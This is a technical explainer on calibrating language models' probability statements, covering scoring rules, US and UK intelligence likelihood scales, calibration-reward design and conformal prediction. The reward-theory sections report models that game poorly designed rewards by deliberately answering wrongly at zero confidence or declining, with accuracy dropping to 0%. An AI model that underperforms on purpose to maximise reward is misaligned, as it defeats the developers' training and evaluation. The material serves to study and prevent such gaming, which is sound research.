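# Calibrating the probability statements of language models, from benchmark questions to geopolitical judgments

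## What a calibrated probability statement is, and how geopolitical questions differ from test questions

Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can state probabilities in words, such as calling a coup "unlikely", or in numbers, such as giving a ceasefire by June a 30% chance. These probabilities are calibrated if claims given a 30% chance turn out to be true about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Researchers have developed several ways to improve calibration, but have tested them mostly on questions with known answers, such as trivia, mathematics and exam items. Intelligence analysts and the officials who read their work want probabilities for wars, elections, treaties and the intentions of foreign governments. It is not obvious that the same methods will work on these questions.

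In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing "probably will continue seeking" in 2026 to set up the conditions for unification with Taiwan without a conflict. The passage is quoted in The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report*. On the official US scale "probably" means 55% to 80%, so a model that shared the judgment might write "70%". A single outcome is some evidence about that forecast, but it can't show that 70% was the correct number. A peaceful year would also be consistent with forecasts of 55% and 99%, and a war would be consistent with 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that the judgment is wrong.

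A collection of forecasts can. Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the thing turns out true and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that the model uses. For a word, the matching test is whether the share of "probably" judgments that come true lies between 55% and 80%.

### Scoring ten forecasts

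Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster can meet it by learning how often events of some type happen (the base rate) and giving that number every time. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. The following example compares three invented models on the same ten questions, four of which resolved "yes".

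| Questions | Outcome | Constant model | Moderate model | Extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | did not happen | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | happened | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 6–7 | did not happen | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 8–10 | happened | 40% | 60% | 90% |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which of the ten events to prepare for. The moderate model is also perfectly calibrated, since one in five of its 20% forecasts and three in five of its 60% forecasts came true, and it separates the likelier events from the others. The extreme model sorts the events exactly as the moderate one does, but it is miscalibrated, because its 90% forecasts came true only 60% of the time.

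Three scores are in common use. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the moderate model that is $(4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 + 2 \times 0.6^2 + 3 \times 0.4^2)/10 = 0.20$. The log score takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

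Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. They differ most at the extremes. A 99% forecast for something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 100%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1, while the log score is infinite. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration and nothing else. It sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast $\bar p_m$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts $n_m$ in the bin:

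$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

For the extreme model, half the forecasts are off by 10 points and half by 30, which gives an ECE of 0.20. This result depends on the bins. If all ten forecasts go in one bin, the average forecast is 50% against a frequency of 40%, so the ECE halves to 0.10 with no change in the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this sensitivity among the measure's faults, along with the fact that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the overall average, as the constant model does. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

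The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them again. Group the forecasts by stated value $p_k$, let $\bar y_k$ be the frequency of "yes" in group $k$ and $\bar y$ the frequency overall:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

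Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups with different outcomes, so higher resolution is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can change it.

| | Constant | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log score | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| – calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
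| – resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| – uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The extreme model scores slightly worse than the constant one, even though its probabilities carry some information about the questions and the constant model's carry none. The extreme model is easy to correct, because replacing every 10% with 20% and every 90% with 60% turns it into the moderate model. No such replacement helps the constant model, because it gives every question the same probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) treats a lower Brier score as better calibration. This is imprecise, because the moderate model's Brier score in the table is 0.04 lower than the constant model's, although the two are equally well calibrated.

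In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, on events after its training data ended, calibration error was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. A constant base-rate forecast scored about 0.216. Perfect rescaling of Opus's probabilities could have lowered its score only to about 0.181, and any further improvement would have required knowing more about the events.

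### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

A model's "confidence" can mean two different quantities. Answer confidence is the probability that the model's own answer is correct. For example, when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4, it answered "3" and gave its confidence as "Medium". Event probability, which intelligence users need, is the probability that something happens in the world, such as a 70% chance that a government falls by December. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that most calibration research measures answer confidence, often on mathematics and reasoning problems. A perfect system would answer all of those problems with 100% confidence, but it would still give some forecasts a lower probability,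 because some of the uncertainty about the future lies in the events themselves.

On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the answer can be converted into a probability for the event, and vice versa. A model that answers "no" with 80% confidence is giving the event a 20% chance. The two are easy to confuse, and at least one published comparison seems to have done so. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi to five models. Nel asked for a "yes" or "no", then for a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer was "yes", which is an event probability. But the instructions also told the models that if they were 70% confident they should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes answer confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but only one of its 300 numbers was below 50. At least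 230 of its "no" answers therefore came with a number that, as Nel had defined it, gave "yes" a probability of 50% or more, so the model was evidently giving its confidence in "no" instead.

Nel scored the numbers as event probabilities. On that reading, events that GPT-5.2 put at 90% or more happened 34% of the time. But by Nel's count of right and wrong answers, about 72% of the answers with numbers above 90 were correct. That is still overconfident, though much less so. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 191 "no" answers and 177 numbers below 50, so it mostly followed the instruction, and it had the lowest ECE of the five models (0.120, against 0.395 for GPT-5.2). Some of that gap probably reflects whether the models gave the probability of the event or their confidence in their answer. This weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration, which rests largely on GPT-5.2.

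The distinction also changes what a Brier score means. *How to measure metacognition* notes that in studies of confidence in one's own decisions, the "outcome" is the subject's own performance. The score's uncertainty term therefore shrinks as the subject improves. A model that gets 95% of a test right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, even if it cannot tell which answers are wrong. Better models get better Brier scores on test questions almost automatically. For event probabilities, the uncertainty term depends on how often the events occur, so it is the same 0.24 or 0.215 for a strong model as for a weak one.

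### The official scales of likelihood words

Intelligence agencies mostly express probability in words rather than numbers. The UK government's stated reason is that a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgments that mostly do not rest on quantitative data. But people disagree about what the words mean. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Agencies therefore use a likelihood scale, an official list of words that each stand for a numerical range. US analysts use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence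 Assessment* (2025).

| US terms (either set) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
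| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The US and UK rows only partly line up. If a model states a probability of 42%, the event is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. Adjacent US bands share endpoints, so 20% belongs to two of them. The UK bands have gaps between them, which Defence Intelligence (2023), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, explains as a way to avoid a false impression of accuracy. A probability of exactly 50% falls in one of these gaps, so the Yardstick has no term for it.

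Both countries also rate confidence, meaning how solid the basis of a judgment is, which is distinct from the two quantities above. The UK rates it high, moderate or low, depending on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. US analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A paper written around 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, illustrates why the two are separate but related. An analyst can say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it makes no sense to say "almost certainly" with low confidence, since weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. According to the paper, analysts and their readers were still confusing the two after years of revised guidance.

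The width of a probability distribution is a rough mathematical counterpart to this kind of confidence. Dai and colleagues treat the event probability itself as uncertain and describe it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have an average of 60%, but the first is narrow, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the second is broad, at 20 points. An analyst with good sources has an estimate more like the narrow curve, and one with a few rumours has an estimate more like the broad one. Whether or not the event happens, both forecasts get the same log score, because the score depends only on the average. Outcomes can therefore test whether "likely" was calibrated, but a single outcome per question gives no direct check on whether "moderate confidence" was justified. Dai and colleagues use the spread of human forecasts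 to compensate.

### From test questions to geopolitical ones

Benchmark questions have known answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, for example, a model picks one of four options and states a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice is correct, where 25 is the calibrated probability for a blind guess. Researchers can score thousands of such questions immediately. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

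An event question asks about the future and comes with a date and a rule for settling it, for instance whether Chinese troops will land on Taiwan's main island before 1 January 2027, as confirmed by two named news agencies. Open-ended questions lack a list of possible answers or a rule that everyone accepts. Much real intelligence work is of this sort, including the judgment about Taiwan quoted above, since there is no accepted test for whether Beijing has stopped "seeking to set the conditions" for unification. The same assessment states that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026). If no invasion happened in 2027, that would not prove the assessment right, since leaders can drop a plan they once had. Betting markets exclude open-ended questions because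 they need a definite outcome to pay the winners. Their records are therefore easier to score, but contain few of the judgments officials most often read.

Questions about world events differ from trivia questions in several ways, each of which can break a method that worked on trivia. One difference is that the answer does not exist yet. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this with a toy experiment. In one condition, the model earns reward for matching a number between 25 and 75. In the other, the number sets the bias of a coin, and the model earns reward for matching the result of the toss, 0 or 100. Training on world events is like the second condition, because researchers observe the outcome but not its probability. A model may also have read about past events in training, so researchers have to run backtests on events that are already settled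 but happened after the training data ends. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) studies a conflict that began after the training of every model it examines.

Feedback on geopolitical questions comes late. A computer can check an arithmetic answer in a fraction of a second, but an answer about the end of 2027 can't be checked until then, when the developer will probably have replaced the model that gave it. Researchers who need results sooner use short-range questions. Nel's 300 questions all closed within a span of 46 days.

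There are few similar geopolitical questions on which to check calibration. Li and colleagues used roughly 1,500 questions from after the training cutoff, of which 34 were geopolitical, and six of Nel's 300 questions fell under "World". If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to each of 34 independent events, the share that happens can range by chance from roughly 55% to 85%, which is wider than the US band for "likely". Geopolitical events are also not independent, since one war can determine the answers to a dozen questions. The results of Li and colleagues look about as noisy as this would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on the 34 geopolitical questions and Opus 4.6 had 0.229, but their scores over all of the roughly 1,500 questions were within 0.01 of each other.

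A correction learned from past forecasts assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and a change of government or a new weapon can end that resemblance without warning. A similar problem occurs even in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on sums where its median accuracy was 21%, and it was underconfident when they tested it on problems where the median was 65%.

Finally, dramatic events such as coups and invasions rarely happen. If two of 100 questions about them resolve "yes", a model that always says 2% has a Brier score of 0.0196, and one that always says 0% has 0.0200, which is almost the same. Their log scores differ greatly, at 0.098 against infinity, but that difference depends on just two events. The usual question sets have a much larger share of "yes" outcomes, such as 40% in Nel's. A rescaling rule tuned on those sets may work badly for probabilities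 near 2%, where the difference between 2% and 10% matters a great deal to anyone who has to plan for the event.

### Five ways to improve calibration

Five families of methods try to bring stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies.

- Training on calibration targets changes the model itself, by correcting or rewarding its stated probabilities according to what turned out true.
- Agreement methods put a question to one model many times, or to several models, and use the share of matching answers or the average probability.
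- Rescaling adjusts the numbers afterwards, for example by Platt scaling, which applies a linear function to the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, often with the effect of extremising, or pushing forecasts away from 50%.
- Conformal prediction uses past cases to control an error rate, such as the chance of releasing a wrong answer in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), on the assumption of exchangeability: that one could shuffle old and new cases together without changing their joint distribution.
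- Mapping onto a likelihood scale replaces each number with the official word for its range, so that writer and reader at least attach the same odds to "likely".

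## Theory of rewards that make honest confidence the best policy

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a program gives it a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the model also states the probability that its answer is correct, the reward can depend on that too. Under some formulas, the model earns the most reward on average by stating the true probability. Others let it overstate its confidence without losing reward, or even reward it for answering incorrectly on purpose.

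### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$ and the model states $q$. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $q^2$ if it is false, so the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is proper. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the expected score is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

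The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, its expected value would be $p + (1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$. For the same 70% claim, the expected penalty would be 0.42 if the model honestly stated 70% but only 0.30 if it stated 100%. The model would therefore do best to claim certainty about everything more likely than not.

Developers usually train reasoning models with a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward gives no incentive to report doubt. It also gives no incentive to answer "I don't know", which gets the same 0 as a wrong guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way and found that nearly all its stated confidences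 were above 90%, although it was right 63% of the time.

The correctness reward harms calibration more when a model samples its answer from a list of options according to its own probabilities. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, picking it 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average and picking it every time earns 0.70, so training pushes the option's probability from 70% up to 100%. *SanSi* (2026) corrects this by subtracting the probability of the chosen option from the reward, and shows that training then optimizes half the Brier score. Where the right answer is known, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) skips the sampling and applies a proper score directly to the probabilities. This has the same optimum and less noise. ConfTuner does something similar for stated confidence.

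### Adding a reward for correct answers

If the Brier score is the only reward and the model chooses the answer, the model can get the best score by giving an answer it knows is wrong. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer has an expected Brier score of 0.24 if it gives that answer and states 60% confidence, but it gets a perfect 0 if it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues used the Brier score as the only reward to train the model that had been right 63% of the time, and both its calibration error and its accuracy fell to zero.

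Their own reward adds a point for being right:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The extra point does not depend on $q$, so the honest probability is still the best one to state. An honest model earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$. It therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be right, and even a long shot beats deliberate nonsense.

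Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had to guess. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and ECE was 0.03. AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did not reach the lower ECE simply by stating 62% every time.

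A little of this gain came from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that step, ECE was 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of the correctness-trained model, which kept the step. The choice of model mattered more, since the same reward only lowered ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 on the newer Qwen3-8B. Calibrated confidence maximises the reward, but training does not always reach that optimum.

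### Which rewards a model can game

How far can a developer vary this reward before the loophole reopens? Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general answer. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence $c$: $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

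$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

The model cannot gain by gaming the reward if, and only if, three conditions hold:

1. $\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c}$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1. This follows from setting the slope of $E$ to zero at $c = p$.
2. The common value of the two fractions, $h(c)$, is never positive. Then $f$ never falls with confidence and $g$ never rises, and $c = p$ is a maximum.
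3. As confidence approaches zero, a correct answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition removes any reason to fail on purpose. An honest model's expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. If correct answers earn at least as much as incorrect ones at zero confidence, the second condition ensures that they also do at every higher confidence, so a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. If $h$ is strictly negative, as in the reward of Damani and colleagues, where it is $-2$ at every confidence, honesty is also the only best policy. The correctness-only reward has $h = 0$, so every confidence earns the same, though the model still has no reason to fail on purpose.

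A developer might multiply the Brier term by a weight $k$ to emphasize calibration. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. If $p = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, that is $0.2 - 2(0.16) = -0.12$, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which earns 0. With $k = 1$, the honest attempt earns 0.04.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberately wrong at 0% |
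|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | –0.08 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | –0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | –0.08 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |

With $k = 2$, honesty earns a higher reward than deliberate failure only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Below 25%, a small improvement in the answer lowers the reward, as the first two rows show.

Tan and colleagues then trained an even smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with these and other rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a HotpotQA variant like the one above and on two sets of mathematics problems.

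| Reward | HotpotQA, both key sources present | HotpotQA, both removed | BigMath | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 67.4% | 42.4% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 67.1% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

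The HotpotQA results fit the theory well. When the Brier term was doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers if it had the sources and more than half if it did not, so it gave up mainly where doing so earned more reward. The log score does worse because its penalty has no upper limit, and a single point for correctness can't offset it. On BigMath, however, doubling the Brier term did almost no harm, even on the hardest third of problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time. The theory's conditions identify when gaming would increase the reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it in a given training run, a question Tan and colleagues leave open.

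Because deliberate failures are very easy to predict, calibration scores do not reveal the problem, and a developer has to check accuracy as well. On the HotpotQA variant as a whole, the model trained with $k = 2$ had a better ECE than the one trained with $k = 1$ (0.041 against 0.064), a better Brier score (0.119 against 0.204) and a better AUROC (0.89 against 0.75).

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

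Many rewards satisfy the three conditions. With all the strict ones, reporting the true probability earns the highest expected reward, but they differ in how much expected reward a model loses by reporting a probability that is too high or too low.

Thinking of a reward as a bundle of bets helps show why honest confidence is the best policy, an approach that Tan and colleagues take from earlier work by Adam Kalai and others. A bet with threshold $t$ adds 1 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ if it is wrong, so it is worth taking when the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer subtracts 9. Stating a confidence of $c$ means taking every bet with a threshold below $c$, so a model that states its true chance of being right takes only the bets worth taking. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted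 bundle of such bets, plus constants.

The Brier term weights a bet by $2(1-t)$, which shrinks as the stakes rise, and it penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. The Brier-log hybrid reward weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes overconfidence heavily. Other rewards put most of the weight on low thresholds, so they penalize overconfidence lightly. The next table orders six rewards from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence. It lists the expected loss from misstating a 70% chance, calculated from the formulas in the paper, and its last two columns show the results on BigMath.

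| Reward | Cost of stating 50% | Cost of stating 90% | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 points | 0.317 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | +18 points | 0.183 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | +4 points | 0.056 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2 points | 0.024 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | –4 points | 0.044 |
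| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | +1 point | 0.047 |

The order is roughly as predicted, and Tan and colleagues report similar trends on most of their other datasets and models. But the order may have another explanation. The model was about 70 points overconfident on BigMath before training, and the rewards near the top of the table may have corrected this less because they penalize errors in either direction very lightly. The correctness-only reward favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, yet it left the model the most overconfident.

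A reward that nobody can game does not always preserve accuracy. The hybrid reward meets all three conditions, but on DeepMath the model trained with it was right 26% of the time, compared with 42% for the model rewarded for correctness alone.

### What changes for event probabilities

A model asked whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by 30 June gives only a probability and cannot alter the outcome. This means it cannot improve its score by deliberately choosing a wrong answer and assigning it 0% confidence. If the event has a 20% chance, stating 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.20, while stating 20% gives 0.16, and lower scores are better. A proper scoring rule is therefore enough by itself to make honest probabilities the best policy, and developers have trained forecasting models with plain Brier rewards.

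The log score also becomes usable, which could matter for forecasts of coups and invasions. Under the Brier score, stating 10% for an event with a 2% chance adds 0.0064 to the average penalty, the same as stating 58% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the log score, the first mistake adds about four times as much as the second. The developer would only have to keep stated probabilities away from 0 and 100%, where the penalty can be infinite.

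The loophole returns if the model chooses which event to predict. If asked what Beijing will do next, it could name something absurd and give it 0%. Damani and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with hidden probabilities, then had to name the next draw and state its confidence, or decline with a confidence of zero. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model declined almost every time and was never right. When the Brier score replaced the log score, it was right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

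The second result also shows that a model can learn calibrated probabilities without seeing the true ones. But that model learned from 10,000 examples of one simple process, and history provides far fewer. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 80% scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. The honest forecast scores better on average, but only by 0.01. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for that difference to reach two standard errors, ten times the number of geopolitical questions in the Polymarket backtest by Li and colleagues.

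Repeated sampling reduces some of this noise on benchmark questions. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, and the share of correct responses estimates the model's chance of being right. But if a model forecasts the same election 32 times, all 32 forecasts are scored against a single result.

A routine step in training can cause overconfidence. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the others in its group and divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of forecasts is close to 70% for an event that does have a 70% chance, the Brier score pushes them up a little when the event happens and down more than twice as much when it doesn't, because the error is larger. Over ten such events, on average, seven small pushes up balance three large pushes down. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the pushes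 about the same size, so the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecasts drift towards 100%. Tan and colleagues leave out the division, citing a bias that Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec found in 2025. Damani and colleagues also leave it out.

### Questions unlike the training questions

All of these proofs concern the reward on the questions used in training. A model might earn that reward by learning to weigh evidence, or by learning to state 30% confidence when a paragraph is missing. Both habits can earn the same reward in training, but only the first helps on other kinds of questions. A model that earns the maximum reward on one kind of question may therefore do poorly on another.

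The HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. This was still well below the ECE of the untrained model (0.40) and the model trained on correctness alone (0.46), so some of the calibration carried over. But all six datasets were benchmarks with known answers. Even on such benchmarks, a good result can be a coincidence. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, because it always stated a confidence of 85% to 100% and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

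A forecasting model could make a similar mistake. If it cannot tell which events in a group are more likely, it gets the best Brier score by giving each event the group's base rate. But a base rate learned from betting-market questions would be far too high for coups.

Open-ended questions pose a more basic problem because they have no outcome from which to compute a reward. A developer could ask a panel of analysts to rule on whether Beijing did "seek to set the conditions" for unification. The model would then do best to state the probability that the panel says yes, taking into account any mistakes the panel tends to make.

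## What conformal prediction guarantees, and what it assumes

Unlike training with a proper reward, conformal prediction doesn't require changing the model. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and uses past cases to make the sets large enough that, say, 90% of them contain the truth. Statisticians call this share the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly wrong, but only on average over many questions, and only if new questions resemble past ones.

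### From past errors to a set of answers

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

1. Collect $n$ past questions with known answers, which the model did not see in training. Give each a score $s_i$ that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
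3. For a new question, work out the score that each possible answer would get if it were correct. The set $C$ consists of every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the true answer $Y$ satisfies

$$\Pr(Y \in C) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new question's true score together with the $n$ old ones. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new score, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) gives a proof of this kind for multiple-choice questions. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model has high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

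With very few cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ and no threshold exists, so the set must contain every possible answer. This happens with eight or fewer past cases for 90% coverage, and with 98 or fewer for 99%. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases that a user might have collected. With 99 independent cases and a 90% target, a particular user's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 34, the number of geopolitical questions in the Polymarket backtest by Li and colleagues, it is nearly 5.

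### Why {yes} does not mean 90%

With 99 past yes-or-no questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, an answer passes when the model gives it a probability of at least 30%.

| Forecast for "yes" | Score of "yes" | Score of "no" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | {yes} |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | {yes, no} |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | {no} |

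The 90% is an average over all questions, including those with the set {yes, no}, which cannot miss, so a set of {yes} does not mean that the event has a 90% chance of happening. If 60 of the next 100 questions get both answers, the expected misses, about ten, all fall among the other 40, and about a quarter of the single answers are wrong. The set also contains less information than the forecast behind it, since 71% and 99% both become {yes}. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, describe an extreme case in which a method returns every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, which gives it exactly 90% coverage.

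In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are wrong when software accepts their answer only if the prediction set contains a single answer. They calibrated the sets for 90% coverage, then tested two small Qwen models on questions that differed from the calibration questions. The smaller model answered 54% of the questions and got 24.5% of its answers wrong. The larger one answered 74% and got 12.1% wrong. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 9 of 27 for the larger. Some of the excess is due to the change of questions, but Saeed and colleagues had expected error rates above 10% because coverage is measured over all questions, including those the models don't answer.

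A related procedure, Learn-then-Test, controls that error rate directly. It tries thresholds on held-out cases, starting with the strictest, and stops when it can no longer show with 90% confidence that fewer than 10% of the released answers are wrong. With a learned risk score, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in only 5 of the 27 tests for one model and 3 for the other. When the model's highest probability was used as the risk score, the smaller model still exceeded the limit in 15 tests, so a certified threshold did not help much if the risk score carried over badly to new tasks.

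### Venn-Abers prediction

The prediction set {yes, no} is little help to an analyst who has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely". *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) presents a method related to conformal prediction that gives a range of probabilities instead. The method uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve from forecasts to observed frequencies and requires only that the curve never falls as the forecast rises. Platt scaling, by contrast, fixes the shape of the curve in advance. Venn-Abers prediction first adds the new question to the past ones as if the event had not happened and fits the curve, which gives a probability $p_0$ for one end of the range. It then repeats the fit as if the event had happened, which gives $p_1$ for the other end.

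Suppose a model states 80% for a new question, and 12 of the 19 past events to which it gave 80% happened. Suppose also that its lower forecasts came true less than half the time and its higher ones more than three quarters of the time, so they do not affect the fit. Then $p_0 = 12/20$ and $p_1 = 13/20$, and the range of 60% to 65% lies within "likely" on both the US and UK scales. With only three such past questions, two of which came true, the range would be 50% to 75%, and the US term could be "roughly even chance" or "likely".

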